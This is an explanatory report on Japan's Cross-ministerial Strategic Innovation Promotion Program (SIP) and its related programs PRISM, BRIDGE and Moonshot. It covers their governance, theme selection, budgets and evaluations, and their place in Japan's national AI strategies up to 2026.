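# Japan's SIP research program and its place in national AI policy

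## How SIP works and how Society 5.0 sets its themes

The Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP) is a Japanese government research program. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the ministries, has run it since 2014 in phases of about five years. Each phase has 11 to 14 themes, such as automated driving, disaster response or quantum technology. Within a theme, universities, national laboratories and companies try to take a technology from basic research to everyday use. Japanese officials call the move into everyday use social implementation, which includes the engineering, rules, business models and public acceptance that a technology needs. SIP spends roughly 30 billion yen a year.

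### Who runs the program and how the money moves

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), chaired by the prime minister, is at the top of SIP's structure. Its 14 members are six ministers, the president of the Science Council of Japan and seven outside experts. The experts also make up SIP's Governing Board, which sets the missions, selects the theme leaders and evaluates the results. The Cabinet Office's *Overview of Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP)* describes two more layers below the board. A program director leads each theme, writes its research plan and chairs a committee that includes the ministries concerned. A managing agency, usually a public research institute or funding body, then issues open calls, signs contracts with the research teams and organises peer review.

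Program directors come from industry or academia and hold a government post while they serve. The OECD's *The Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP)* (2020) compares the role to that of a program manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency. It also notes that hardly any other country lets an advisory council like CSTI manage and fund a research program itself.

According to the OECD, the government finances SIP by taking 4 percent from every ministry's science and technology budget. This provided 32.5 billion yen in fiscal 2014 (the Japanese fiscal year starts in April), and the figure was 28 billion in fiscal 2024. The Governing Board sets the budget for each theme every year. Once the national budget has passed, the Cabinet Office transfers the money to the managing agencies, which pay the researchers.

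A small example of the last step is the call for bids issued in August 2025 by the National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS), which manages the materials theme. It offered a single contract, worth up to 150 million yen, to study how a shared support platform for materials companies could run smoothly. The call, *マテリアル事業化イノベーション・育成エコシステムの構築 2025年度 公募要領* (2025), gave bidders less than four weeks to apply and scheduled the result for ten days after the deadline.

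### A vision that arrived two years late

SIP's first themes came from a 2013 strategy that predates the government's use of the term Society 5.0. CSTI's predecessor consulted industry associations and academics for the strategy, which listed five challenges: clean energy, healthy ageing, infrastructure, regional revival, and reconstruction after the 2011 earthquake. According to the OECD, expert committees turned these into ten themes, and CSTI added an eleventh, cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, in fiscal 2016.

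Society 5.0 entered policy in January 2016 with the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, the cabinet's five-year plan for research covering fiscal 2016 to 2020. A later Cabinet Office text analysis of the first five plans found that the terms "Society 5.0" and "social implementation" first appeared in the fifth. Society 5.0 is so numbered because it is meant to follow the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies.

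The 2024 white paper of Japan's education and science ministry (文部科学省), *ＡＩがもたらす科学技術・イノベーションの変革*, defines Society 5.0 as a human-centred society that achieves both economic development and the solution of social problems through systems that closely merge cyberspace and physical space. In these systems, connected devices link people and things and gather information about them, and AI delivers the right information to people when they need it. The word "human-centred" describes the society as a whole, and the definition contains no test for judging whether a particular AI system is safe or fair.

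In a survey for the Cabinet Office, respondents weighed their hopes against their fears for several pictures of life in Society 5.0. Hopes outweighed fears for work, energy, public administration and farming, among other fields. The two were about equal for self-driving cars, buses and trains. Fears outweighed hopes for health care, pictured as AI diagnosing illness and robots operating from a distance. Respondents feared misdiagnosis and malfunctioning machines.

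Officials first used Society 5.0 to redescribe SIP work already under way, and the 11 themes stayed the same. Kazuo Kyuma, then a full-time member of CSTI, gave a talk on national innovation strategy subtitled "toward realising Society 5.0". Kyuma (2017), *我が国の科学技術イノベーション戦略*, presents SIP as one of the programs for achieving that vision.

The second phase, which began in 2018, was the first chance to choose themes after the Society 5.0 vision had been set out. It started a year earlier than planned because companies wanted no break in the work. Of its 12 themes, one was titled photonics and quantum technology for Society 5.0, and another, on security for connected devices, had a "secure Society 5.0" as its stated aim. Two others had AI in their names. In *Society5.0社会実装で世界を先導するイノベーション先進国に向けて* (2019), a set of proposals for the next Basic Plan, the electronics industry association JEITA credited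 SIP with developing services in particular fields but wanted a faster spread to every industry.

### How the third phase got its themes

For the third phase, which began in fiscal 2023, the Cabinet Office reversed the order and started with the vision. It used backcasting, in which planners describe a desired future and work back to the research it requires. Shiroyama (2024) lists SIP among Japan's mission-oriented innovation programs, which start from a social goal. Backcasting fits that description better than the first phase's approach did.

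The desired future came from the Sixth Basic Plan, for fiscal 2021 to 2025. The plan's summary, *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画（概要）*, hosted by the agriculture ministry (農林水産省), redefines Society 5.0 as a sustainable and resilient society in which each person can find their own form of well-being. The COVID-19 pandemic and the climate crisis led to this change of emphasis.

In September 2021 the Governing Board set up a panel of experts from industry, academia and government to draw up a list of research areas. The Cabinet Office's *次期 SIPの制度設計等に係る検討結果の中間整理について* (2022), an interim summary of the redesign, records the advice to work backward from the desired future only as far as broad problems, and to bring in promising technologies from the bottom up at the same time. By the end of 2021 there were 15 candidate areas.

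Then the Cabinet Office asked outsiders for research ideas. By the end of February 2022 it had 971 submissions: 384 from universities, 292 from companies, 235 from national research institutes and similar bodies, and 60 from other organisations. The counts appear in the Cabinet Office's *次期戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）のPD候補の選定について* (2022), a paper on choosing candidate program directors. Staff sorted the ideas into a draft structure for each theme. The 43 ideas on mobility, for example, included laser sensors, drone landing sites, shared traffic data and a measure of quality of life.

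An open call for candidate directors followed in April 2022, and the board was due to confirm one for each of the 15 areas on 26 May. Each candidate chaired a task force for a feasibility study, which had to examine whether ideas were technically workable, commercially viable and acceptable to the public, and then select those with the largest likely effect. The resulting draft research plan went to public comment before the Cabinet Office advertised the director's post again.

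In its third phase, SIP measures progress on five scales, one each for technology, business, regulation, social acceptance and skilled people. The scales help a team see where it is stuck, for example when its device works but its market has no rules yet. Reviewers also attached conditions to individual plans. In the Cabinet Office's *各課題候補に係る個別評価意見* (comments on each candidate), they told the team on inclusive communities to decide how to measure well-being before spending any money, and to avoid tying towns to a single supplier.

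The final list of fourteen themes left out one candidate, "fundamental technology and rules for the safe use of AI and data", which was the only one with AI in its title. It had received only 21 submissions, but four of the selected themes had received fewer, so low outside interest cannot be the whole explanation.

Society 5.0 may have had little influence on the choice of themes, since it is broad enough to justify almost any useful technology and many of the themes continue earlier work. Eight of the 14 take up a subject from the second phase: food, health care, the ocean, energy, disasters, mobility, quantum technology and materials. Infrastructure maintenance goes back to the first phase. The five new themes are inclusive communities, learning and working after the pandemic, the circular economy, robots that work alongside people, and the virtual economy. The well-being language of the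 Sixth Basic Plan is easiest to recognise in the first two of these. The second phase's general digital themes, on big data and AI, on linking sensors to cyberspace and on device security, have no direct successor, though the AI candidate that was dropped would have come closest.

### Thirteen themes in fiscal 2026

By fiscal 2026 the number of themes had fallen from 14 to 13. On 26 March 2026 the Governing Board divided 30.42 billion yen among the 13, held back 0.68 billion for needs that might arise during the year, and set aside 0.85 billion for running costs, for a total of 31.95 billion. These figures come from the Cabinet Office's spending plan for the year, *令和8年度戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）の実施方針* (2026). A month earlier, at the midpoint of the phase, an evaluation committee had graded all 14 themes. The grades are in the Cabinet Office's *ＳＩＰ第３期課題中間評価／令和８年度予算配分について* (2026). The table shows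 the budgets and grades beside the number of ideas that each area attracted in 2022.

| Theme (short title) | Submissions, 2022 | Grade, February 2026 | Fiscal 2026 (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean security | 80 | S | 6.98 |
| Quantum technology | 26 | A | 3.11 |
| Disaster response | 191 | A | 2.74 |
| Health care | 98 | A+ | 2.74 |
| Infrastructure management | 217 | A | 2.17 |
| Food supply | 68 | A | 2.10 |
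| Mobility | 43 | A | 1.85 |
| Energy management | 67 | A | 1.83 |
| Circular economy | 77 | A+ | 1.76 |
| Virtual economy | 12 | A | 1.52 |
| Robots working with people | 17 | A+ | 1.32 |
| Inclusive communities | 16 | A | 1.31 |
| Learning and working after the pandemic | 16 | A | 1.00 |
| Materials start-ups | 22 | A+ | none |
| Safe use of AI and data | 21 | not adopted | none |

No theme on the 2026 list is named for AI, but several use it. The committee praised the health-care theme, for example, for including medical language models in its scope. Almost a quarter of the money goes to the ocean theme, which includes mining rare-earth mud from the seabed. The ocean theme received the only S, the top grade, but the committee said an accurate assessment was difficult because it did not have access to some technical information.

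All the grades warrant some caution, because none was below A and an A requires only 60 percent of the available points. The evaluation committee also complained that some peer reviewers whose reviews it used had judged themes by their promise, or by faith in their directors, rather than by progress against the plan.

The materials theme left the list with an A+. It was meant to build a support system that would turn Japanese materials research into start-ups worth a billion dollars or more, and the committee commented that it had produced results in three years and could stand on its own. The program director, Shosuke Kiba, an investor in materials companies, told the theme's steering committee much the same on 23 March 2026. Kiba (2026), *マテリアル事業化イノベーション・育成エコシステムの構築 次年度以降の方針・展望*, reports that three years had largely tested the original hypothesis and that the results would pass to a new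 association. The contract that NIMS advertised in August 2025 also ran only to the end of that fiscal year.

This evidence suggests that the project graduated early rather than being cancelled for poor work. It is still unclear how independent the project is. Kiba called the result a prototype, warned that the support it offers is very expensive to provide, and asked the state to keep funding it as a system.

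### What the people inside SIP think of it

The Cabinet Office also evaluated the program as a whole. It created a working group separate from the Governing Board to make the evaluation more objective (Cabinet Office, *令和７年度ＳＩＰ制度中間評価の進め方について*, 2025), though the board approved the final report. The main evidence was a survey conducted from November 2025 to January 2026, which received 166 responses.

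Most respondents were satisfied. The least popular feature was the matching fund, which requires companies to contribute their own resources alongside public money. In the Cabinet Office's *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）SIP第3期 制度中間評価報告* (19 March 2026), 34 percent of those with an opinion judged the rule inappropriate or somewhat inappropriate. Among staff of the managing agencies, who handle the paperwork, the share was over half on some of the questions. Among the design questions, the evaluation process drew the next-highest share of negative answers, at 21 percent. One respondent objected to the volume of documents that reviewers demanded after less than two years of actual research.

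Backcasting was well received, with about 86 percent of those who had an opinion approving of how SIP sets and changes its themes. However, one participant complained that contracts with the firms that helped with the feasibility studies took so long to sign that only about half a year remained, too little for a proper investigation. If such delays were common, some of the 14 plans were based on less preparation than the procedure implies.

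The survey's weakness is that nearly everyone who answered was spending SIP's money or administering it. Respondents included 56 research leaders, 38 program directors and deputy directors, 30 project managers and agency staff, 18 Cabinet Office officials and 11 from other ministries. Only 13 fell under "other". The survey is therefore useful for identifying rules that get in the way of the work, but not for finding out whether hospitals, towns or passengers got anything from the research, why some companies stayed away, or whether the ministries would have spent the money better themselves. The percentages also leave out people who answered "don't know", 23 of them on the matching fund and 31 on the setting of themes.

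The report proposes changes that go beyond the complaints. Projects would last three to five years depending on the subject, although about 80 percent of respondents with an opinion did not object to the present length. The argument for shorter projects was that technology now changes quickly. The Cabinet Office also wants to drop the full yearly evaluation, keep budgets unchanged until the midpoint and allow much larger changes then. Program directors would serve terms of at most five years, renewable once. The Cabinet Office would continue to choose themes by backcasting from the future, but would also forecast from current trends.

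### The Seventh Basic Plan and the next SIP

Eight days after that report, on 27 March 2026, the cabinet adopted the Seventh Basic Plan, for fiscal 2026 to 2030. The Cabinet Office's *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026) treats "the conventional Society 5.0" as background and defines the future the government wants under two other headings. The first is a prosperous, safe and secure society, in which advances in fields such as AI and quantum technology sustain economic growth and the nation's security is assured. National security was not part of the 2016 definition. The second heading, a society in which every person can pursue their own kind of well-being, comes almost unchanged from the Sixth Basic Plan.

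The Seventh Basic Plan also changes SIP's purpose. The program is to concentrate its funding on social problems connected with 17 areas of emerging and basic technology, one of which is AI and advanced robotics. It should create opportunities as well as solve problems, and its research teams should be able to change course more quickly. The next SIP will have to combine backcasting, which starts from a need and leaves the choice of technology open, with a list of technologies that partly settles that choice in advance.

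In the plan, the government also calls for CSTI to keep its work in running programs to a minimum and concentrate on planning, which would reduce the role that the OECD found unusual. During the drafting, Mamoru Mitsuishi, president of the Science Council of Japan and a member of the expert panel that prepared the plan, warned that readers might take such wording to mean that mission-oriented projects like SIP no longer mattered, according to Cabinet Office minutes. The final text keeps the principle but does not settle who would run SIP instead.

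SIP's small budget limits what any redesign can achieve. According to the plan, the government's science and technology budgets totaled 43.6 trillion yen over the five years to fiscal 2025, or about 8.7 trillion a year. SIP's 31.95 billion yen is less than half a percent of that annual average.

On 23 July 2026 the Governing Board created a review panel to help prepare SIP's next phase. Its members are four academics, four people from industry, four CSTI members and one academic who can look at Japan from abroad. Under the Cabinet Office's *次期戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）の在り方検討会の設置について* (2026), the panel has to describe the society Japan should aim for and recommend target areas for research, taking account of the 17 fields in the government's growth strategy and of links with national security. It must also consider how to divide the budget, what kinds of real-world use should count as success,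 and who takes over a project when SIP funding stops.

At the July meeting, a board member named Sato said this list left out business, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *ガバニングボード（第168回）議事要旨* (2026). He wanted the panel to consider whether SIP projects lead to actual commerce and where in a supply chain Japanese firms could win. The official in charge promised to take this into account. The panel was scheduled to meet three times between September and November and give the board an interim report in November. The board was to choose candidate themes in December 2026. Under the new Basic Plan, AI and 16 other areas of technology are each eligible for their own theme, but the panel's terms don't guarantee one for any of them.

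## What PRISM, BRIDGE and Moonshot do alongside SIP

CSTI steers two research programs besides SIP. BRIDGE gives ministries extra money to move research results toward everyday use, and the Moonshot Research and Development Program pays for high-risk research, mostly with goals for 2050. BRIDGE replaced an earlier fund called PRISM in fiscal 2023.

During a 2019 review of PRISM, an official told outside experts that SIP was for incremental innovation, where public money brings results into use sooner, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. The official said that ImPACT, Moonshot's predecessor, was for disruptive innovation, which often fails but has a large effect when it works. The Cabinet Office ran both SIP and ImPACT itself, whereas under PRISM it added money to other ministries' existing projects. BRIDGE also works through the ministries.

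| | SIP | PRISM | BRIDGE | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Since fiscal 2014 | Fiscal 2018 to 2022 | Since fiscal 2023 | Research since 2020 |
| Who proposes | Governing Board sets themes, directors write plans | Ministries, from existing projects | Ministries, from new or existing projects | Government sets goals, researchers apply to lead projects |
| Who decides | Governing Board | Governing Board | Governing Board | CSTI or the health policy headquarters (goals), funding agencies (projects) |
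| Where the money goes | Managing agencies, then research teams | Ministries, as a top-up | Ministries | Funds held by four agencies |
| Duration | About five years | Yearly reviews, main check in year three | Up to three years | Up to ten years, with a decision in year five |
| Main test of success | Progress on five readiness scales | Company money attracted | Use in society | Progress toward 2030 and 2050 targets |
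| Budget | 28 billion yen (fiscal 2025) | 10 billion yen (fiscal 2018) | 10 billion yen (fiscal 2025) | Multi-year fund of 411.4 billion yen |

### PRISM and the search for private money

PRISM, the Public/Private R&D Investment Strategic Expansion Program, grew out of a December 2016 initiative to raise research spending by government and business. CSTI picked areas where it expected public research to attract private investment. Ministries registered projects in those areas, and the Governing Board decided which would get extra funding. In fiscal 2018, about 5.6 billion yen went to digital and sensor technology and 3.4 billion to construction, infrastructure and disaster prevention.

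In March 2019, shortly before the government published its AI Strategy 2019, the Cabinet Office turned PRISM's cyberspace technology area into a dedicated AI area. The AI area's budget averaged 6.1 billion yen a year in fiscal 2019 and 2020, according to government budget data, more than half of PRISM's annual total of about 10 billion yen.

The top-ups could be a large part of a project's budget. In fiscal 2018 PRISM supplied 480 million of the 1.6 billion yen for a project on applying AI to productivity, health care and transport, according to NEDO, the industrial research agency that ran the project. The Cabinet Office also used the money to pair ministries. It combined the health ministry's search for drug targets with AI algorithms from laboratories under the education and science ministry, and it brought a smell sensor from NIMS to farms and dairies.

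PRISM's official measure of success was the amount that participating companies contributed, with a target of about a quarter of the state's spending. The 2019 reviewers found this too narrow. One of them pointed out that a ministry expecting a top-up could request less for the project in its own budget and spend the difference elsewhere. He said evaluators would have to compare projects with and without the extra money to find out what PRISM had achieved. An official answered that his office looked at how many years a top-up would save, and that budget examiners checked both PRISM and the ministries' own requests. The program had already passed its target in its first year, and the official admitted he was not sure a quarter was the right figure. All six reviewers voted for partial improvement and, in their joint comment in the Cabinet Office's record, called for tracking what each top-up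 had changed.

Company contributions rose from about 4.2 billion yen in fiscal 2019 to an expected 7.2 billion in fiscal 2020. The Cabinet Office's *官民研究開発投資拡大プログラム（PRISM）制度中間評価結果報告* (2021), the official mid-term evaluation, judged PRISM effective on this basis. The increase is good evidence that companies took part, but weaker evidence that PRISM caused them to invest more, since some might have spent the money anyway. The evaluation also criticized PRISM, which was meant to change what companies do, for having only university and national laboratory staff as project directors and for making little direct contact with companies.

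### BRIDGE and the step into use

Hiromichi Shinohara, who chaired the Governing Board when BRIDGE began, said that PRISM's projects had started from the technology and that many had considered only the developers' side. His remarks appear in *5.6 billion yen allocated to 33 projects proposed from seven ministries* (2023), a news article republished by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder. Under BRIDGE, ministries can propose both new and existing projects, and evaluators consider how feasible real-world use is as well as how mature the technology is.

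In the first round, seven ministries and agencies submitted 42 proposals worth about 14 billion yen, and the board gave 5.6 billion to 33 of them. The economy ministry received 350 million for joint research on AI and robotics with Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. The health ministry received 363 million for a databank combining patients' medical records, genomes and images.

The rules have since settled into a yearly cycle, which the Cabinet Office's *BRIDGEについて* (2026) sets out as of April 2026:

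1. The Governing Board chooses priority topics. The first for fiscal 2026 is faster use of results from SIP and the ministries' own programs, and the second is combining research with AI, quantum technology and other strategic fields.
2. Ministries submit plans. Each plan names a project director, gives the total cost and the share requested from BRIDGE, and explains what will happen when the money ends.
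3. The Cabinet Office consults SIP program directors and other experts, and the BRIDGE evaluation committee assesses the plans.
4. The board fixes each project's budget and duration, and the Cabinet Office transfers the money to the ministry.
5. The ministry appoints the director, who normally selects the research team through an open call.

When a SIP theme covers the same subject as a BRIDGE project, the theme's program director continues to advise the project. About 6 billion of BRIDGE's 10 billion yen in fiscal 2025 was for research projects of this kind. Most of the rest went to measures such as start-up support, university reform and the use of technical standards.

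One current project is developing AI agents for schools, meaning software that can carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. Kyosuke Takami of Osaka Kyoiku University, which specialises in teacher training, leads a team of five that works with the National Institute of Informatics and other partners. They also test the agents in schools and try to turn the results into something teachers can use. The university posted information about the trials on the project's website, *BRIDGE Program*, on 15 June 2026. It is too early to tell whether the agents help pupils or save teachers time.

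An AI tool for training police officers to interview children has gone through the whole cycle, from funding to final evaluation. Officers need practice because children are easily influenced by the way an adult asks a question. Some police forces already used an on-screen avatar as the child, but a human operator had to judge the officer's questions and give feedback. The National Police Agency won 104 million yen in the first round to develop a tool with an AI company that could take over more of the operator's work. The Cabinet Office's *令和６年度終了施策 BRIDGE最終評価について* (2025) lists the project among 20 that ended by fiscal 2024 and went to the evaluation committee in September 2025.

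This last step is open to criticism. At a Cabinet Office meeting on policy evaluation, an outside member named Arami asked why SIP and BRIDGE measured their success by the evaluation committee's grades when they could count cases of use. She also questioned whether the people who set a program's direction should evaluate it, according to the Cabinet Office's record. In May 2025, the committee for the two programs was made up of three Governing Board members, including the board's chair, and the head of the team that oversees both programs. The members know the programs well, but they were grading projects that the board had approved.

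### Moonshot's descent from ImPACT

The government set up ImPACT in 2013 as a five-year program for research with no guarantee of success. It chose researchers with ambitious ideas as program managers and let them run their own projects. CSTI later judged that some managers had achieved significant results very quickly. But its *The basic approach for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018), which set up ImPACT's successor, criticized other projects as neither daring nor original enough and the program for involving few foreign researchers.

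Moonshot starts from a goal for society. CSTI sets most of the goals, and the government's health policy headquarters sets those for medicine. Ministries turn each goal into a research concept, and one of four funding agencies appoints a program director, who helps select several project managers through an open call. The director is supposed to manage the projects as a portfolio, combining safe projects with risky ones, moving money toward those that progress and stopping those that do not. Because the agencies hold the money in multi-year funds, they can support research for up to ten years.

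After five years, CSTI decides whether to continue each goal. Four of the ten goals reached this point in November 2025, and the Cabinet Office's summary recommended continuing all four with revised targets.

### Goal 3 and its robots

Goal 3 is to create, by 2050, AI robots that learn and act by themselves and live alongside people. The working group that proposed it in 2019 pointed to Japan's working-age population, which it expected to fall from about 75 million to 53 million by 2050. In the Cabinet Office's *Expanding frontiers through co-evolution of AI and robots* (2019), the group also predicted that progress toward AI able to learn and evolve like humans would soon stall, so it recommended developing AI and robots together.

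The government set three long-term targets for Goal 3, each with an intermediate target for 2030. The wording below follows the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3*.

| By 2050 | By 2030 (original version) |
|---|---|
| Robots that people feel comfortable with, that match or exceed human physical abilities and that grow along with a person's life | Robots that behave well with people under certain conditions and that over 90 percent of people feel comfortable with |
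| A robot system that thinks and acts by itself to discover important scientific principles | Robots that help to find principles and solutions for specific problems |
| Robots that make their own decisions in places where people can hardly work | Robots that work unattended under human supervision in specific circumstances |

Research began in December 2020. The 11 projects of the first five years cost 26.3 billion yen, and the most expensive, at 5.4 billion, developed swarms of small robots to explore caves on the Moon. A team at Waseda University built AIREC, a robot for care and housework that can safely touch people. It learned a range of movements from little training data, and evaluators gave the project an S for exceeding its plan, according to JST. Other teams used robots to find substances that make plants hardier, which was more efficient than earlier methods, and tested installing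 solar panels on a simulated lunar surface.

The outside evaluators were less impressed by the program as a whole. They gave it the grade for programs where it is uncertain whether some milestones will be met or where circumstances have prevented the expected results. In JST's *令和7年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標3）*, they praised many individual results but found that most teams had worked separately and that the director's idea of AI and robots evolving together had not reached them. They also thought some projects had concentrated on early commercial use when they should have been doing more fundamental research for 2050.

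The evaluators held their final meeting on 27 November 2025, the day before CSTI was due to decide on Goal 3. CSTI continued the goal but dropped all three of the 2030 targets. In its draft of the decision, the Cabinet Office described progress as steady and attributed the change to developments abroad, where American and Chinese companies were connecting generative AI to humanoid robots and testing them in factories and warehouses. The program's leaders had warned in their slides for an April 2025 hearing (Cabinet Office, 2025) that companies were getting close to Goal 3's targets and that the research might have to speed up. The 2019 working group had been right to combine AI with robots, but it had underestimated how fast AI would improve.

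There are now two targets for 2030. The first is a prototype humanoid that can complete a series of tasks at a particular kind of site, such as a factory, hospital or home, with some human support. It must cope with changing conditions without seeming awkward in practical use, and be good enough to attract private investors. The second is to lay the technical foundations for a humanoid that can handle any situation.

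The 90 percent target was the only original 2030 target with a number, and it made ordinary people's reactions part of the test. The new wording keeps the idea that a robot should not seem awkward, but does not specify who judges this or how many must agree. The 2050 target on comfort still stands, and some of the new projects study comfort directly. One will use virtual reality to find out how a robot should move in public to seem less frightening or obstructive. Another will look for bodily signals that show how much force feels comfortable when a robot helps someone move.

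The new program director, Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo, chose 14 projects from 53 applicants. Three large projects can receive up to 3 billion yen each over five years, four specialised ones up to 1 billion each, and seven small ones up to 100 million each over three years. The limits add up to 13.7 billion yen in direct costs, well below what the first 11 projects cost. AIREC continues under a new leader, Tetsuya Ogata, who aims for it to change adults' incontinence pads by 2030. In *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」*, Kuniyoshi (國吉, 2026) describes these plans and asks for extra money to build more prototypes and add new research topics.

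### Comparing the budgets

The Cabinet Office's overview of June 2025 lists fiscal 2025 budgets of 28 billion yen for SIP and 10 billion for BRIDGE, and a Moonshot fund of 411.4 billion that the agencies spend over many years. Dividing the fund by ten, which gives about 41 billion a year, is not a reliable way to estimate yearly spending, because the ten goals did not all start at the same time and costs vary from year to year.

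Moonshot's Goal 3 cost an average of 5.3 billion yen a year in its first five years. That is less than SIP's ocean theme received in fiscal 2026, but more than any other SIP theme received that year.

### Whether results pass between the programs

Some SIP results have moved on to BRIDGE. In its second phase, SIP developed a system that combines flood and landslide forecasts with information on local weak points to help towns decide when to evacuate. The land ministry then received 238 million yen from BRIDGE to extend the system from single towns to whole river basins. The health ministry used BRIDGE for a medical AI platform that followed SIP's AI Hospital theme, and its databank project agreed on common database specifications with SIP's current health-care theme.

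However, BRIDGE projects didn't necessarily have existing results to pass on. One of the six projects in the Cabinet Office's *令和５年度終了施策BRIDGE最終評価について* (2024) was meant to prepare for the early spread of SIP's third-phase results in Southeast Asia. It ended in fiscal 2023, the year the third phase began, so there can't have been many results yet.

The connection between SIP and Moonshot is weaker. The draft decision on Goal 3 listed SIP, which has its own robotics theme, first among the related programs, and the director was to plan how to work with them. Kuniyoshi's plan of July 2026 names an industry association for AI robots and two JST programs as partners, but not SIP. For other ministries' programs, the plan includes only exchanging information and looking for ways to cooperate.

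SIP is supposed to take research all the way into use, so it is not obvious why a second program is needed to finish the job. The official reply in 2019 was that each program has its own purpose and that the Governing Board keeps them distinct. BRIDGE's evaluators tried to maintain that distinction in 2023. According to Cabinet Office minutes, they objected to two otherwise good proposals because they were plain research, unconnected to putting SIP's second-phase results to use.

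SIP's record provides a better argument for BRIDGE. In fiscal 2022, three years after SIP's first phase ended, the Cabinet Office checked what had become of that phase's 11 themes. It expected some to have large economic effects, but found that SIP needed to involve user companies more, work more closely with ministries and plan better for continuing the work after SIP funding ended. BRIDGE addresses the last two problems by giving the next stage to a ministry, which can often change the relevant rules or use the result itself.

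The risk that Moonshot will overlap with SIP has grown. JST's evaluators wanted Goal 3 to concentrate on fundamental research for 2050, but the goal's new targets call for a prototype by 2030 that private investors would pay to develop. This brings Goal 3 closer to the kind of work SIP already funds.

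## SIP's role in Japan's AI strategies since 2017

Between 2017 and 2026 the Japanese government issued three national AI strategies, a set of principles for AI in society, an AI law and two plans under that law. SIP's themes run for about five years, which limited how much these documents could change the program. The table shows what stage SIP had reached when each strategy or plan came out. *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), Tagui Ichikawa's paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, lists the councils behind the three strategies.

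| Strategy or plan | Body in charge | Main emphasis | Stage of SIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Technology Strategy, March 2017 | AI Technology Strategy Council | Research system and industrial use | Third year of first phase |
| AI Strategy 2019, June 2019 | AI Strategy Implementation Council | Skilled people and research | Second year of second phase |
| AI Strategy 2022, April 2022 | New AI Strategy Study Council | Use of AI in society | Selection of third-phase themes |
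| First AI Basic Plan, December 2025 | AI Strategy Headquarters | Catching up in use and development | Third year of third phase |
| Second AI Basic Plan, July 2026 | AI Strategy Headquarters | AI agents, specialised AI and robots | Fourth year of third phase |

The 2017 strategy came early enough to influence the choice of SIP's second-phase themes, but AI Strategy 2019 came too late. AI Strategy 2022 appeared while the Cabinet Office was choosing themes for the third phase. It emphasized putting AI to use, but one candidate theme on AI was still dropped.

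### The 2017 strategy and its three research centres

Prime Minister Shinzo Abe ordered the first strategy, and the government built it around research centres under three ministries. The economy ministry had the AI Research Center, set up in April 2015 at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). The education and science ministry had a centre set up a year later at RIKEN, a national research institute. The communications ministry had the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT).

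The strategy's roadmap covered productivity, health care and welfare, and mobility. SIP was already working on automated driving. PRISM's link to the roadmap is easier to trace, because the NEDO project it gave extra funding in fiscal 2018 covered the same three fields. According to Ichikawa, the strategy then went somewhat astray because the government's arrangements for implementing it were inconsistent, and a new council prepared the next strategy.

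### The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

On 29 March 2019 the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a committee of ministers, adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The document presents AI as a key technology for Society 5.0, but one that Japan can use well only if people, companies, laws and public services change too. It calls the result an "AI-ready society". Three values describe what that society should respect: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Seven principles follow from them:

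1. Human-centric: AI must not infringe basic human rights. People should decide for themselves how to use it, without becoming too dependent on it or falling victim to manipulation.
2. Education and literacy: everyone should have the chance to learn about AI, so that it does not widen social gaps.
3. Privacy: the use of personal data must not harm anyone's freedom, dignity or equality.
4. Security: society should weigh AI's benefits against its risks and avoid relying on one or a few particular systems.
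5. Fair competition: no country or company should exploit a dominant position in AI to gather data or compete unfairly.
6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI should not lead to unjust discrimination, and people should get suitable explanations of when it is in use and how it handles data.
7. Innovation: universities, companies and governments should cooperate across borders and fields, and the state should reform rules that stand in the way.

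These principles are for society as a whole, including the state. Developers and businesses are expected to draw up their own rules in line with them. The sixth principle comes closest to what officials now call trustworthy AI. It does not specify how to measure whether a system is fair or an explanation is good enough, so that technical problem is left to researchers.

Ichikawa contrasts the principles with the European Union's ethics guidelines of April 2019, which emphasize human oversight of machines. Ichikawa reads the Japanese text as focusing more on people misusing AI or relying on it too heavily, and attributes this difference to religion and popular culture, in which Japanese people tend to see robots as friends. Such broad cultural explanations are hard to test, and the Japanese text's focus on over-dependence is also partly about keeping machines under control.

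### AI Strategy 2019 and AI Strategy 2022

AI Strategy 2019 set four objectives for Japan: to train more people for the AI era, relative to its population, than any other country; to lead in applying AI in industry; to develop the technology for a sustainable and diverse society; and to take a leading part in international networks for AI research and education. The education targets were the most concrete. Each year, about 250,000 university and technical college students were to learn to apply AI in their own fields.

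The research agenda had four parts: the basic theory of AI, devices and computer architecture, "trusted quality AI", and the components of larger AI systems. Trusted quality AI included systems that can explain their results. The centres at AIST, RIKEN and NICT were to lead a national research network, which began work in December 2019. The strategy set a deadline and listed the responsible ministries for most measures, so the work remained spread across the government. The Cabinet Office could add money to the ministries' AI projects through PRISM.

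AI Strategy 2022 kept the four objectives and added another, numbered zero, on protecting people from imminent crises such as pandemics and major disasters. It also placed more emphasis on putting AI to use. Both changes suited SIP, which had long worked on disasters and emphasized everyday use.

By Ichikawa's count, sentences on governance made up only 2.5 percent of the strategy's text, compared with 24 percent in Britain's 2021 strategy and 65 percent in the EU's 2020 white paper. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the white paper was written to prepare for a law and Japan's economy ministry had issued separate governance guidelines in January 2022. Ichikawa also points out that Japanese officials had studied AI ethics for years.

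### The AI Promotion Act and the new headquarters

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the government paid more attention to risk. In May 2023 the Cabinet Office set up an AI Strategy Council, which quickly published a summary of the problems raised by generative AI but still preferred voluntary action by companies. In February 2024 a team from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed requiring developers of the most advanced systems to notify and report to the government. Ichikawa thinks the party worried more about foreign criticism of Japan's laws than about harm in Japan.

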